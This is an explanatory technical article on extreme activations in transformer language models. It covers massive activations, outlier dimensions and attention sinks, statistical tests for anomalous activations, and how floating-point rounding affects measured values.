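# Telling informative extreme activations from numerical artefacts in deep networks

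## What is an extreme activation, and what could it be a sign of?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is a number the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output. Most activations in a trained network are small and roughly similar in size. But in many networks, a very few are thousands of times larger than the rest and appear in the same places for many different inputs.

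An extreme activation could be a sign of several things. It may reflect something important about the input, or it may be a large fixed number that the network's internal computation relies on. It may also be a by-product of training that the task doesn't require, or a result of the computer's arithmetic. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, have to tell these cases apart before they can say anything about what the value means.

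### Activations inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, patches of an image) and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. Papers call the positions in this list dimensions, channels or features, and mean the same thing. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In models of the Llama type, Meta's family of openly released language models, each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

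$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + F_{\ell}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell})\big)$$

The running vector **h** is the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a large number that an early block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add the extreme values and a few late blocks cancel them.

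RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalisation, rescales the vector to a standard length before each block reads it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

Here ‖**h**‖ is the length of **h**, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. (In practice, code also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.) No coordinate can be larger than the length of its vector, so no coordinate of the result can exceed √*d*, which is 64 in a model of width 4,096.

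A toy case with *d* = 4 and three tokens shows what this does to an extreme value. Let the residual stream hold

- token 1: (1, −1, 1000, 1)
- token 2: (1, 1, −1, 1)
- token 3: (1, −1, 1, 1)

Tokens 2 and 3 have length 2, which equals √4, so RMSNorm does not change them. Token 1 has a length of about 1,000, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.002, −0.002, 2, 0.002), shrinking the 1,000 to 2 and the other entries almost to zero. If token 1 had been (−3, 2, 1000, 4), the result would have been (−0.006, 0.004, 2, 0.008), so the next block would have received almost the same input.

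Attention comes next. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, fixed weight matrices turn every normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens *i* and *j* is the product of query *i* and key *j*, divided by the square root of the head's width, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

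In a language model the sum runs over token *i* and the tokens before it. The head's output for token *i* is the average of the values, weighted by *A*. Suppose a head of width 1 uses the first coordinate as the query, twice the third as the key and the fourth as the value. Token 3 has query 1, the three keys are 4, −2 and 2, and softmax gives weights of 0.88, 0.002 and 0.12. The output is about 0.12, because token 1 gets most of the weight and contributes a value of only 0.002. Without token 1 the output would be 1.0.

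Token 1 behaves here as an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, uses the term for a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention while carrying little information. The survey explicitly excludes tokens that receive much attention because they matter. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. A token with a key that attracts attention and a near-zero value is a harmless place for it.

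Under the survey's formal criterion, token *j* is a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds τ times the average total, where τ can be as high as 1,000. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average total is always 1. In the toy case, the first token receives 2.88 out of a possible 3. With τ = 1,000, only a sequence of more than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink, so the number of sinks depends on the length of the text as well as on the model.

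### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called the largest values "massive activations" in their paper *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They ranked the numbers in a hidden state (the residual stream of all tokens after one layer) by magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, the largest was 2,622, about 13,000 times the median of 0.2. The next three were 1,547, 802 and 477, the fifth was 157, and the tenth was 46.

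"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" gives what it calls a loose criterion: an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. The paper counts four in LLaMA2-7B. The fifth-largest value, 157, is not counted but is roughly 785 times the median, so the cutoff is not sharp. All four massive activations lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after layer 2 and stay nearly the same size until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has only two, both at the first token.

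*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a cut-off of 1,000 times the mean magnitude instead of the median. The mean is less stable because the outliers themselves raise it. Four values of the size found in LLaMA2-7B, in a short sentence with some 40,000 activations, add about 0.14 to the mean, which is a lot when the median is 0.2.

### Outlier dimensions

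An older line of work began with the problem of storing activations as 8-bit integers to save memory. The simplest method scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds the rest. If the largest value is 2,622, one rounding step is about 20.6 and everything below 10.3 rounds to zero. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state above, the hundredth-largest value is 10.6, so about a hundred numbers would stay nonzero.

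In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for the values responsible for this kind of damage in models of up to 13 billion weights. They call a dimension an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They set all three thresholds empirically. They chose 6.0 because keeping every larger feature in 16-bit precision stopped the loss from 8-bit rounding, and they chose the two percentages so that exactly one dimension would qualify in their smallest model, which has 125 million weights. In a model of 6.7 billion weights, the rule picked out about 150,000 outlying values per text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions.

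A threshold tuned in this way may not suit other models. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same rule to another set of models with 6 billion weights and found no outlier dimensions. Most variants still had none when the magnitude threshold was lowered to 4.2, the level at which one dimension of a 410-million-weight model qualified. Finding no outliers under the 2022 rule therefore depends on the cut-off and how the model was trained, as well as on its size.

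### Why the two are different things

A massive activation is a single value at a particular token and dimension, whereas an outlier dimension has large values at many tokens. To check whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions, Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 rule to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, counting only dimensions that qualified on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, none of which contained massive activations. This is expected, because a dimension with enormous values at only two of 4,096 tokens falls far short of the rule's 6% requirement.

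The two kinds may be harder to separate in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, certain channels have outlying values at every token position, with the most extreme values at the first token. A single channel in that model can therefore look like both kinds.

Inconsistent terminology also causes confusion. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the terms in use in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*. An "outlier feature" is also called a "normal outlier" or a "channel-wise outlier", while a "massive activation" is also called a "massive outlier" or a "token-wise outlier". An and colleagues use "outlier" for both. To interpret a finding about "outliers", a reader therefore needs to know which kind the researchers measured.

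### How large the values are in current models

LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and its successors differ from it in normalisation, training and structure. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest absolute activation in each of 24 released models from eight families, measured over 5,000 text samples. The maxima range from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Model size does not explain the spread, since Qwen3-32B has slightly more weights than the largest Gemma but peaks at 35,328. The maximum was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 models.

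The survey also reports peaks that are lower by factors of 14 and 23 in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. However, that comparison covers only two pairs of Qwen models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, has a peak of 43,008.

By the survey's count, 20 of the 24 models contain massive activations in the sense of 2024. It applies the criterion with a twist, however, and compares the peak with the median of the one token that carries it, where the original definition uses the median of the whole hidden state. The change matters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which fails. Its peak of 7,968 is only 573 times the token's own median of 13.9. Yet nine-tenths of the activations listed for that model lie below 1.37, so under the original definition the ratio would exceed 5,000 and the model would pass. Massive activations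 are plainly still common, but "20 of 24" is a figure that moves with the definition. (The survey also describes the 2022 threshold for outlier dimensions as "6σ". It is a plain magnitude of 6.0, with no standard deviation involved.)

### Four possible verdicts

Researchers can't use any of these thresholds to determine what a value is for. Once they have found an extreme activation, they can draw one of four conclusions about it.

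An extreme activation may be a *numerical artefact*, produced by finite-precision arithmetic, the choice of scale or the way the activations were recorded. Overflow is the simplest example. The largest number the common 16-bit format can hold is 65,504, and nineteen products of 60 × 60 already add up to more than that, so a layer full of moderately large values can return infinity. Dettmers and colleagues suspected that such overflow makes 16-bit training unstable in large models. To rule out software bugs, they tested models from three training frameworks.

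A *training by-product* is a real, reproducible activation that the task does not require. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model whose largest activation was 3,818. The same model with an extra normalisation step after each block peaked at 520 and predicted text no worse. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 9.8, compared with 10.1 without the extra step.

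An extreme activation is a *functional constant* if the trained network depends on it and its value hardly changes with the input. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 over 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA2-13B the spread is about 1% of the mean. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that after normalisation the whole vector of a sink token is almost the same for every text, so a stored average can replace it. An and colleagues instead interpret its role as context-dependent scaling, in which a head can use the sink to increase or decrease its own contribution.

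An *information-bearing activation* varies in a way that reveals something about the input, the label or the training data. A much-cited example comes from vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Some background patches acquire vectors with unusually large norms. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises the evidence that these vectors have lost the detail of their own patch but contain enough information about the whole image to classify it. Sun, Chen and colleagues dispute this interpretation and regard these activations as fixed biases too.

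A value can be both a by-product and a constant, since "by-product" describes where it comes from and "constant" describes what the finished network does with it. A network may depend on a number that a slightly different architecture would never have produced. Part of the current disagreement about massive activations involves this overlap. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million weights that received a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outlier formed again inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that it has a function. This finding, that outliers return when the residual stream has less to do, is compatible with the normalisation result, which shows that their size depends on where the normalisation sits. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan,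 Ali and colleagues (2026) link the values to resistance against small hostile changes in the input, but still call the reasons for their appearance poorly understood.

### Needed, and yet uninformative

The distinction that causes the most trouble is between a value the network needs and a value that tells an observer something. In the equation *y* = *Wx* + *b*, removing the bias *b* changes every output, but reading *b* reveals nothing about *x*. Similarly, in the toy network, replacing the 1,000 in token 1 with zero raises the head's output for token 3 from 0.12 to 1.02, but replacing it with 900 or 2,000 leaves the output at 0.12. The head depends on a large number being there, but the exact number hardly matters. LLaMA2-7B shows the same pattern, since zeroing four activations ruins the model, while setting them to their averages leaves its perplexity practically unchanged.

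Whether an extreme activation is informative depends on what one wants to learn from it. In LLaMA2-7B, a text with a full stop or a line break has four massive activations and a text with neither has two, so their number indicates whether the text contains either mark, even if their sizes reveal almost nothing about the input. Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise in many steps. According to *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the size of their massive activations follows the timestep, meaning how far the removal of noise has got, while the text prompt has a negligible effect. The size could therefore indicate the stage of the process but almost nothing about the requested image.

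Someone who mistakes a constant for content will find meaning where there is none. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two vectors represent similar things, is 1.00 for the two versions of token 1 above, (1, −1, 1000, 1) and (−3, 2, 1000, 4), but −0.11 without the third coordinate. Real models show a milder form of the problem. Across the models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable dimension accounts for about 9% of all variance on average and the top five for about 19%, so the researchers repeated their analysis with those five capped. The opposite mistake is to delete such dimensions as noise. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that outlier dimensions in language models favour frequent tokens, a preference an analyst would miss by removing those dimensions first.

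## Which statistical tests show that an activation is anomalous?

A statistical test compares an observation with what one would expect under a null hypothesis, which describes the case where nothing unusual is happening. For example, the null hypothesis might be that all activations in a hidden state are independent draws from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. An activation is therefore anomalous only relative to a reference distribution, and the choice of reference matters at least as much as the choice of test. Researchers usually compare a trained network's activations with those of an untrained copy, with the same activations after a random rotation, or with the activations that ordinary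 inputs produce.

Sun and colleagues found four massive activations in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state, which can serve as a running example. The hidden state has about 40,000 activations (roughly ten tokens with 4,096 coordinates each), and their median magnitude is 0.2.

### The ratio to the median and the largest of *n* Gaussian draws

The criterion for massive activations uses the ratio to the median, which is defined without a null hypothesis, so a ratio of 1,000 has no p-value. Turning the ratio into a test requires specifying how large the largest value should be under a null hypothesis.

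For *n* independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the largest magnitude is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2n)}$$

Half of all Gaussian magnitudes lie below 0.674σ, so a median of 0.2 implies that σ is about 0.297. With *n* = 40,000, the formula gives 0.297 × 4.75, or about 1.4. This is slightly too high, and a more exact version gives 1.29. The prediction grows slowly with the number of draws. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 16.8 million activations, it is still only about 1.75.

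The null hypothesis is that the whole hidden state comes from one Gaussian, and a largest value above 1.44 would reject it at the 5% level. The observed largest value is 2,622, about 1,800 times that threshold.

This is an overwhelming rejection, but it establishes less than one might think. The hundredth-largest activation in the same hidden state is 10.6, so at least a hundred values exceed the Gaussian maximum, and only four of them count as massive. The test has rejected the Gaussian shape of the hidden state without singling out those four. Under a different null hypothesis they might not even be surprising. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example of a distribution with very heavy tails, and 40,000 Cauchy draws with a median magnitude of 0.2 typically have a maximum of several thousand. (The Cauchy distribution fits badly elsewhere. It would put the top 1% of magnitudes above 12.7,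 whereas in LLaMA2-7B the top 1% starts at 1.1.)

A closely related test uses the crest factor, which is the largest magnitude in a token's vector divided by the vector's root-mean-square. For Gaussian vectors a few thousand coordinates wide, the more exact formula predicts a crest factor of 3.7 to 4.0. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured it at the inputs to the linear layers of recent Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They found values of 7 to 47 in the original coordinates and 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation, which is close to the Gaussian prediction. They recommend the crest factor as a warning sign that rounding will damage the signal, but don't claim that it predicts benchmark performance.

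### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For a vector with *D* coordinates and mean μ, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The null hypothesis is that the coordinates behave like Gaussian draws, in which case κ should be close to 3. (Some papers report "excess kurtosis", which subtracts the 3.)

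Suppose one token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,622, another is −1,547 and the rest are about as small as the median. The mean is 0.26, which is small enough to ignore. The two large values give an average square of about 2,263 and an average fourth power of about 1.293 × 10¹⁰. The other 4,094 coordinates add only about 0.09 to the average square. The kurtosis is therefore 1.293 × 10¹⁰ divided by 2,263², or about 2,526.

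That number depends more on how many coordinates share the spread than on how large the values are. If a single coordinate dominated the vector completely, κ would be about *D* − 2, or 4,094. Two dominant coordinates of equal magnitude and opposite sign would give about 2,048, and the example lies between these cases. Dividing both extreme values by ten, to 262 and −155, lowers the kurtosis by less than 1%. So a kurtosis in the thousands means that one or two coordinates dominate the vector, but they could be 100 times or 10,000 times larger than the rest.

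The ceiling of *D* − 2 also makes it hard to compare models of different widths. *From Attention to Activation* reports the first token's kurtosis, averaged over layers, for four GPT-2 models trained in the standard way. The last two columns below compare each average with its ceiling.

| Width | Kurtosis of the first token | Highest possible | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 314 | 510 | 62% |
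| 768 | 515 | 766 | 67% |
| 1,024 | 820 | 1,022 | 80% |
| 2,048 | 1,657 | 2,046 | 81% |

The kurtosis grows about fivefold from the narrowest model to the widest. Most of that growth comes from the width itself, because the maximum possible kurtosis rises with width, and the measured kurtosis goes only from 62% to 81% of that maximum. The paper derives the same linear growth from a simple model with one outlier in Gaussian noise, and concludes that wider models should have higher kurtosis.

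### Why a random rotation should bring the kurtosis to 3

A Gaussian null hypothesis for a trained network needs some justification, since nobody designed the activations to be Gaussian. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives one. Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, apply matching rotations to the matrices, and get a network that computes the same function with different coordinates. (This is exactly true only for some forms of normalisation.) On this view, no single coordinate should be special, and the network's representations should lie along directions unrelated to the axes.

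A standard way to draw a random direction in *D* dimensions is to draw *D* independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. Each represented feature therefore contributes roughly Gaussian numbers to the coordinates. A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is again Gaussian, so the coordinates of the full activation vector should have a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis separately for each token and averaged over many tokens. In a model with 200 million weights, it was far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. (They also trained models with rotated residual streams to find the cause.)

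The second result follows from geometry alone. If one applies a uniformly random rotation to any fixed vector, the expected value of its kurtosis, measured around zero, is

$$\frac{3D}{D+2}$$

which is 2.9985 for *D* = 4,096. It makes no difference whether the vector started with a kurtosis of 3 or 2,526. The rotated activations are a useful reference for exactly this reason, because they keep the length of every vector and the angles between vectors, and lose only the alignment with the coordinate axes. A large gap between the two kurtosis values shows that the network favours certain axes, in other words that it has a privileged basis. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the reverse doesn't hold. A kurtosis of 3 could also come from a network with a privileged basis in which the features themselves have Gaussian activations.

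The rotation also doesn't make the extreme value harmless. The vector in the example has a length of about 3,044, which a random rotation spreads over 4,096 coordinates with a standard deviation of about 48. The typical coordinate then has a magnitude of 32, some 160 times the median of the original hidden state. No coordinate stands out within this token any more, but the token's values are still much larger than those of neighbouring tokens. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports that in two layers with massive outliers, rotation made the rounding error worse than no transformation did, because the vector had too few coordinates to spread such large values thinly.

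A kurtosis of 3 in every layer does not determine how accurate a network will be after quantization. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found activation kurtosis above 200 in many layers of LLaMA2-7B and about 3 in all of them after a random rotation. They then tried 100 random rotations and rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits. On reasoning tasks, the best rotation scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst.

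Two mistakes can spoil the rotation check. The first is rotating the coordinates in separate blocks, which engineers sometimes do for convenience. At one input of Qwen3-4B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rotation in 19 blocks of 512 left a crest factor of 7.0, because an outlier can spread only within its own block. The second is pooling the coordinates of different tokens when computing kurtosis. If one of ten rotated tokens has a standard deviation of 48 and the other nine have 0.3, the pooled kurtosis is about 30, even though each token is Gaussian. Averaging the kurtosis of individual tokens, as Elhage and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

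### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions. Its one-sample version starts from the empirical distribution function *F*ₙ(*x*), the share of the *n* observations that are at or below *x*, and measures the largest vertical gap between this and a reference curve *F*:

$$D_n = \sup_x \left|F_n(x)-F(x)\right|$$

The null hypothesis is that the observations are independent draws from *F*, which the researcher fixed, including its mean and standard deviation, before seeing the data. For large *n*, the test rejects at the 5% level when *D*ₙ exceeds 1.358/√*n*, for any continuous *F*.

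The KS statistic depends only on how many values lie on each side of a point, so the four massive activations among 40,000 values can move the empirical distribution function by at most 4/40,000, or 0.0001, however large they are. The critical value is 1.358/200, or about 0.0068, which is 68 times larger. If the other values followed the reference curve, about 270 of them would have to move to the far end before the test rejected. The KS test is therefore unsuitable for finding a few enormous values, and a non-significant result is no evidence that there are none.

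Researchers often standardise the data, subtracting the sample mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation, before comparing it with a standard Gaussian. In the example, the four extreme values raise the sample standard deviation from about 0.3 to about 16. Dividing by 16 crowds nearly all the other values together near zero, and the KS statistic jumps to about 0.47. The test now strongly rejects the Gaussian, but the largest gap occurs at ordinary activations of around 1 in magnitude, and the statistic alone does not show that four values caused the rejection.

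Standardising also invalidates the usual critical values, because a curve fitted to the data lies closer to the data than the true curve would. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) demonstrates this with 10,000 samples of 2,500 Gaussian numbers each. When the mean and variance were estimated from the same sample being tested, the p-values clustered near 1 instead of spreading evenly, so the test would reject much too rarely. In 1967, Hubert Lilliefors computed corrected critical values, which are about 30% lower than the standard ones according to *Remarks on the methods of investigations of alignment of galaxies* (2011).

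The two-sample version replaces the reference curve with a second set of observations. Its null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the 5% critical value for samples of sizes *n* and *m* is about

$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

A natural second sample is an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture and random initial weights. If the untrained copy already has the extreme values, training can't be their cause. If only the trained network has them, something about training produced them, though this doesn't show that the task requires them. The KS test is a blunt way to make this comparison because it also detects changes in scale. If training only doubled the standard deviation of Gaussian activations, the KS statistic would be 0.16, far above the critical value of 0.0096 for 40,000 activations on each side, so the test would reject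 even though neither network has an outlier. Comparing kurtosis or the ratio to the median works better, since neither depends on the overall scale. The comparison should use several random initialisations, since any single one may be unusual.

### Large samples and dependent activations

Real activations never follow a theoretical distribution exactly, so any test will reject that distribution given enough data. For example, if the true distribution deviates from a Gaussian by a gap of 0.01, the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. But the critical value falls below 0.01 once *n* exceeds about 18,400, and a researcher can collect that many activations from a language model with five texts of 4,096 tokens. Above that size, the p-value mostly reflects the amount of data.

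Activations are also not independent. Normalisation makes the coordinates of a vector depend on one another, and tokens in the same text share a context. For example, recording one coordinate at all 4,096 tokens of 100 texts gives 409,600 values. The KS critical value would be 0.002 if these were all independent, but 0.136 if the tokens within each text were near-copies of one another, because there would in effect be only 100 independent values. The correct value is somewhere between the two, and the standard KS table doesn't give it.

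*Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct the KS test for both dependence between values and parameters fitted to the data. The method cuts a series into blocks of neighbouring values, about *n*^(1/3) long, and joins randomly chosen blocks into artificial series of the original length. It refits the parameters to each artificial series and computes the KS statistic, with a correction that centres the result. The distribution of these statistics replaces the standard table of critical values. The method assumes that the distribution of values stays the same along the series. Activations in language models violate this assumption at the first token, where massive activations usually occur, so resampling whole texts would be safer.

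Another response is to drop the exact null hypothesis and decide in advance how large a deviation matters. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which studies how single coordinates, which they call neurons, respond to different classes of text. They call a test for perfect normality "overly strict for real-world data". For each neuron in Llama-3.2-3B, they standardised the activations on texts of one class, such as sports news, and counted the neuron as practically normal if the KS statistic was at most 0.1. More than 99.8% of neurons passed on four of the five datasets, and 91% passed on the fifth. The average kurtosis ranged from 3.2 to 4.0.

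This is a sensible use of the statistic because the size of the gap, unlike a p-value, doesn't change systematically with sample size. But a threshold of 0.1 is generous. A perfectly flat distribution, standardised in the same way, has a KS statistic of 0.06 and would pass. So would an even mixture of two Gaussian groups whose means lie 2.7 of their own standard deviations apart, which has two distinct humps and a KS statistic of about 0.05. The threshold also allows rare extreme values. A neuron that is Gaussian except on one text in a thousand, where it reaches 30 times its usual standard deviation, has a KS statistic of about 0.08 and passes, even though its kurtosis is about 225. One such neuron in a thousand would raise the average kurtosis by only 0.2. The results support the claim that most neurons have roughly bell-shaped activations within a class, but they can't rule out hidden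 subgroups or a few neurons with outliers.

The same study also shows that a neuron with no extreme values can still carry information about the class of a text. For the neurons that respond most to a class, the bell curves for different classes had different centres and limited overlap.

### Empirical p-values from ordinary inputs

Researchers who don't want to assume any particular curve can compare an activation with earlier activations of the same unit. Record the unit on *B* ordinary inputs, giving values *z*₁ to *z*_B, and let *z* be its value on the input under test. The empirical p-value for an unusually high activation is

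$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : z_b \ge z\}}{1+B}$$

where the numerator counts the reference values at least as large as *z*. The null hypothesis is that the new input produces activations from the same distribution as the ordinary ones, in which case *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A small *p* means that the unit reacted unusually to this input. It doesn't reveal which property of the input caused the reaction.

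The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is extreme compared with the rest of the hidden state but ordinary compared with its own values on other texts. Its value of 2,622 is less than half a standard deviation above its average over 100 texts. If the values on those texts are roughly Gaussian, about a third of ordinary texts would produce a value at least as large. A drop to 50 would be far more informative, even though no threshold for massive activations would detect it.

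Testing many units also produces false positives. In a layer of 4,096 units where nothing is unusual, about 205 will have p-values below 5%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a unit needs a p-value of about 0.000012 or less. With *B* reference inputs, an empirical p-value can't be smaller than 1/(1 + *B*), so reaching that threshold takes at least 81,919 reference inputs. With only 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099, and no unit in the layer could pass.

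One way around this is to test whether there are too many small p-values overall. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, used a statistic called Higher Criticism. For a set of *N* p-values, of which *N*_α are below a level α, it is

$$\phi = \frac{\left|N_\alpha-\alpha N\right|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

If 300 of 4,096 units have p-values below 5%, instead of the expected 205, φ is about 6.8. With independent units, the count would be nearly seven standard deviations above its expected value, even if no single unit passed the Bonferroni threshold.

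Rateike and colleagues looked for false statements in the activations of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 units per layer. As a reference, they recorded its activations on true sentences about cities, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya". They then computed p-values for 800 test sentences, 10% of which were false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". A search algorithm looked for the combination of sentences and units with the highest score, trying levels of α from 0.05 to 0.5. They used the test labels only afterwards, to check which sentences the algorithm had flagged.

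In layer 20, a search that combined unusually high and unusually low activations flagged 13% of the sentences. Of those, 45% were false, compared with 10% expected from random flagging. The flagged sentences included 60% of all the false ones. A classifier trained on labelled true and false statements about other topics flagged more of the false sentences (74%) but was right less often (33%). In layer 24, the share of correct flags rose to 69%, though it varied a lot between test sets. With BERT, an older and much smaller model, the searches did about as well as chance.

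These results are good evidence that OPT-6.7B processes the two kinds of sentence differently. However, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring combination out of a vast number, so φ no longer has its usual distribution, and even a test set of only true sentences would produce a high maximum. The results also depended on the definition of "extreme". A search based on two-sided p-values, in the same model and layers, was right in only 15% to 16% of cases.

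The researchers attribute the difference in activations to falsehood, but a unit that reacts to unusual combinations of words would produce the same p-values. A sentence that places Surrey in Kenya, for example, is both false and an unusual combination of words. Separating the two explanations would require a reference set of true sentences that are just as unusual.

The tests above can all show that an activation differs from a reference, but not what the difference means. A recording error that multiplied one coordinate by 10,000, a constant that the network relies on, and a unit that detects the start of a text could all put the value 2,622 in the same place. The ratio to the median, the kurtosis and the KS statistic would be identical in all three cases. Telling them apart requires changing something, such as the arithmetic, the activation itself, the input or the training.

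## Does the extreme value come from the arithmetic or the measurement?

The arithmetic is the easiest factor to change, because doing so takes no new data or retraining. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which can encode at most 65,536 different values, so almost every activation is a rounded version of what exact arithmetic would give. Rounding could in principle explain an extreme value's size, its constancy or its position in one particular coordinate.

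### How floating-point formats space their numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent *e* and a fraction of *p* bits. Its magnitude is

$$\left(1+\frac{k}{2^{p}}\right)2^{e},\qquad k=0,1,\dots,2^{p}-1$$

so the representable numbers between 2^*e* and 2^(*e*+1) lie 2^(*e*−*p*) apart. The gap doubles at every power of two. Since 2,622 lies between 2¹¹ (2,048) and 2¹² (4,096), its exponent is 11.

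| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap near 0.2 | Gap near 2,622 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000000015 | 0.00024 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00012 | 2 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00098 | 16 |

FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently between precision and range. FP16 is more precise, but BF16 is the usual choice for training because it covers the same range as the 32-bit format.

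Published values often show which number format was used. The value 2,622 is even but not a multiple of 16, so it is consistent with FP16, whereas BF16 would have rounded it to 2,624. The peak of 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, the largest in the survey of 24 open models, is exactly 170 × 4,096, and BF16 values of that size are 4,096 apart. The neighbouring BF16 values are 692,224 and 700,416, so the measurement is far less precise than its six digits imply.

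### Could rounding make a massive activation look constant?

When a block adds its output to the residual stream, the computer rounds the sum to the nearest representable number. An addition smaller than half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers therefore changes nothing. For an activation of 2,622, additions below 1 are lost in FP16 and additions below 8 are lost in BF16. The median activation in the same hidden state is 0.2, so a contribution of ordinary size to that coordinate disappears.

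The same loss occurs wherever a program repeatedly adds small numbers to a large stored one. In models that carry a memory from token to token, a BF16 memory stops changing if each update is too small relative to the stored value, which *Lost in Rounding* (2026) calls "write erasure". *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that in reinforcement learning with Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.3% to 0.7% of the BF16 weights change in a typical step.

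A massive activation reduces precision only in the coordinate that holds it, because each floating-point number has its own exponent. In the 8-bit integer scheme, by contrast, one large value sets the rounding step for the whole table.

Rounding could partly explain why, for a given text, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B barely change between layers 2 and 30. Those 28 layers make 56 additions to the residual stream. If each addition were just under 1 and had the same sign, rounding in FP16 would discard a total change of almost 56, or about 2% of the activation's value. In BF16 the discarded change could reach 448, or 17%. Rounding can therefore make a slightly drifting value exactly constant, but in FP16 it can't hide a large drift.

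Rounding can't explain why the value is similar in different texts. Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 141 over 100 texts, which is about 70 times the gap between adjacent FP16 values at this magnitude, or 9 times the BF16 gap. Rounding with gap Δ adds an error with a standard deviation of about Δ/√12, which is 0.6 for FP16 and 4.6 for BF16. Either format could have recorded much smaller differences, so the limited variation comes from the network.

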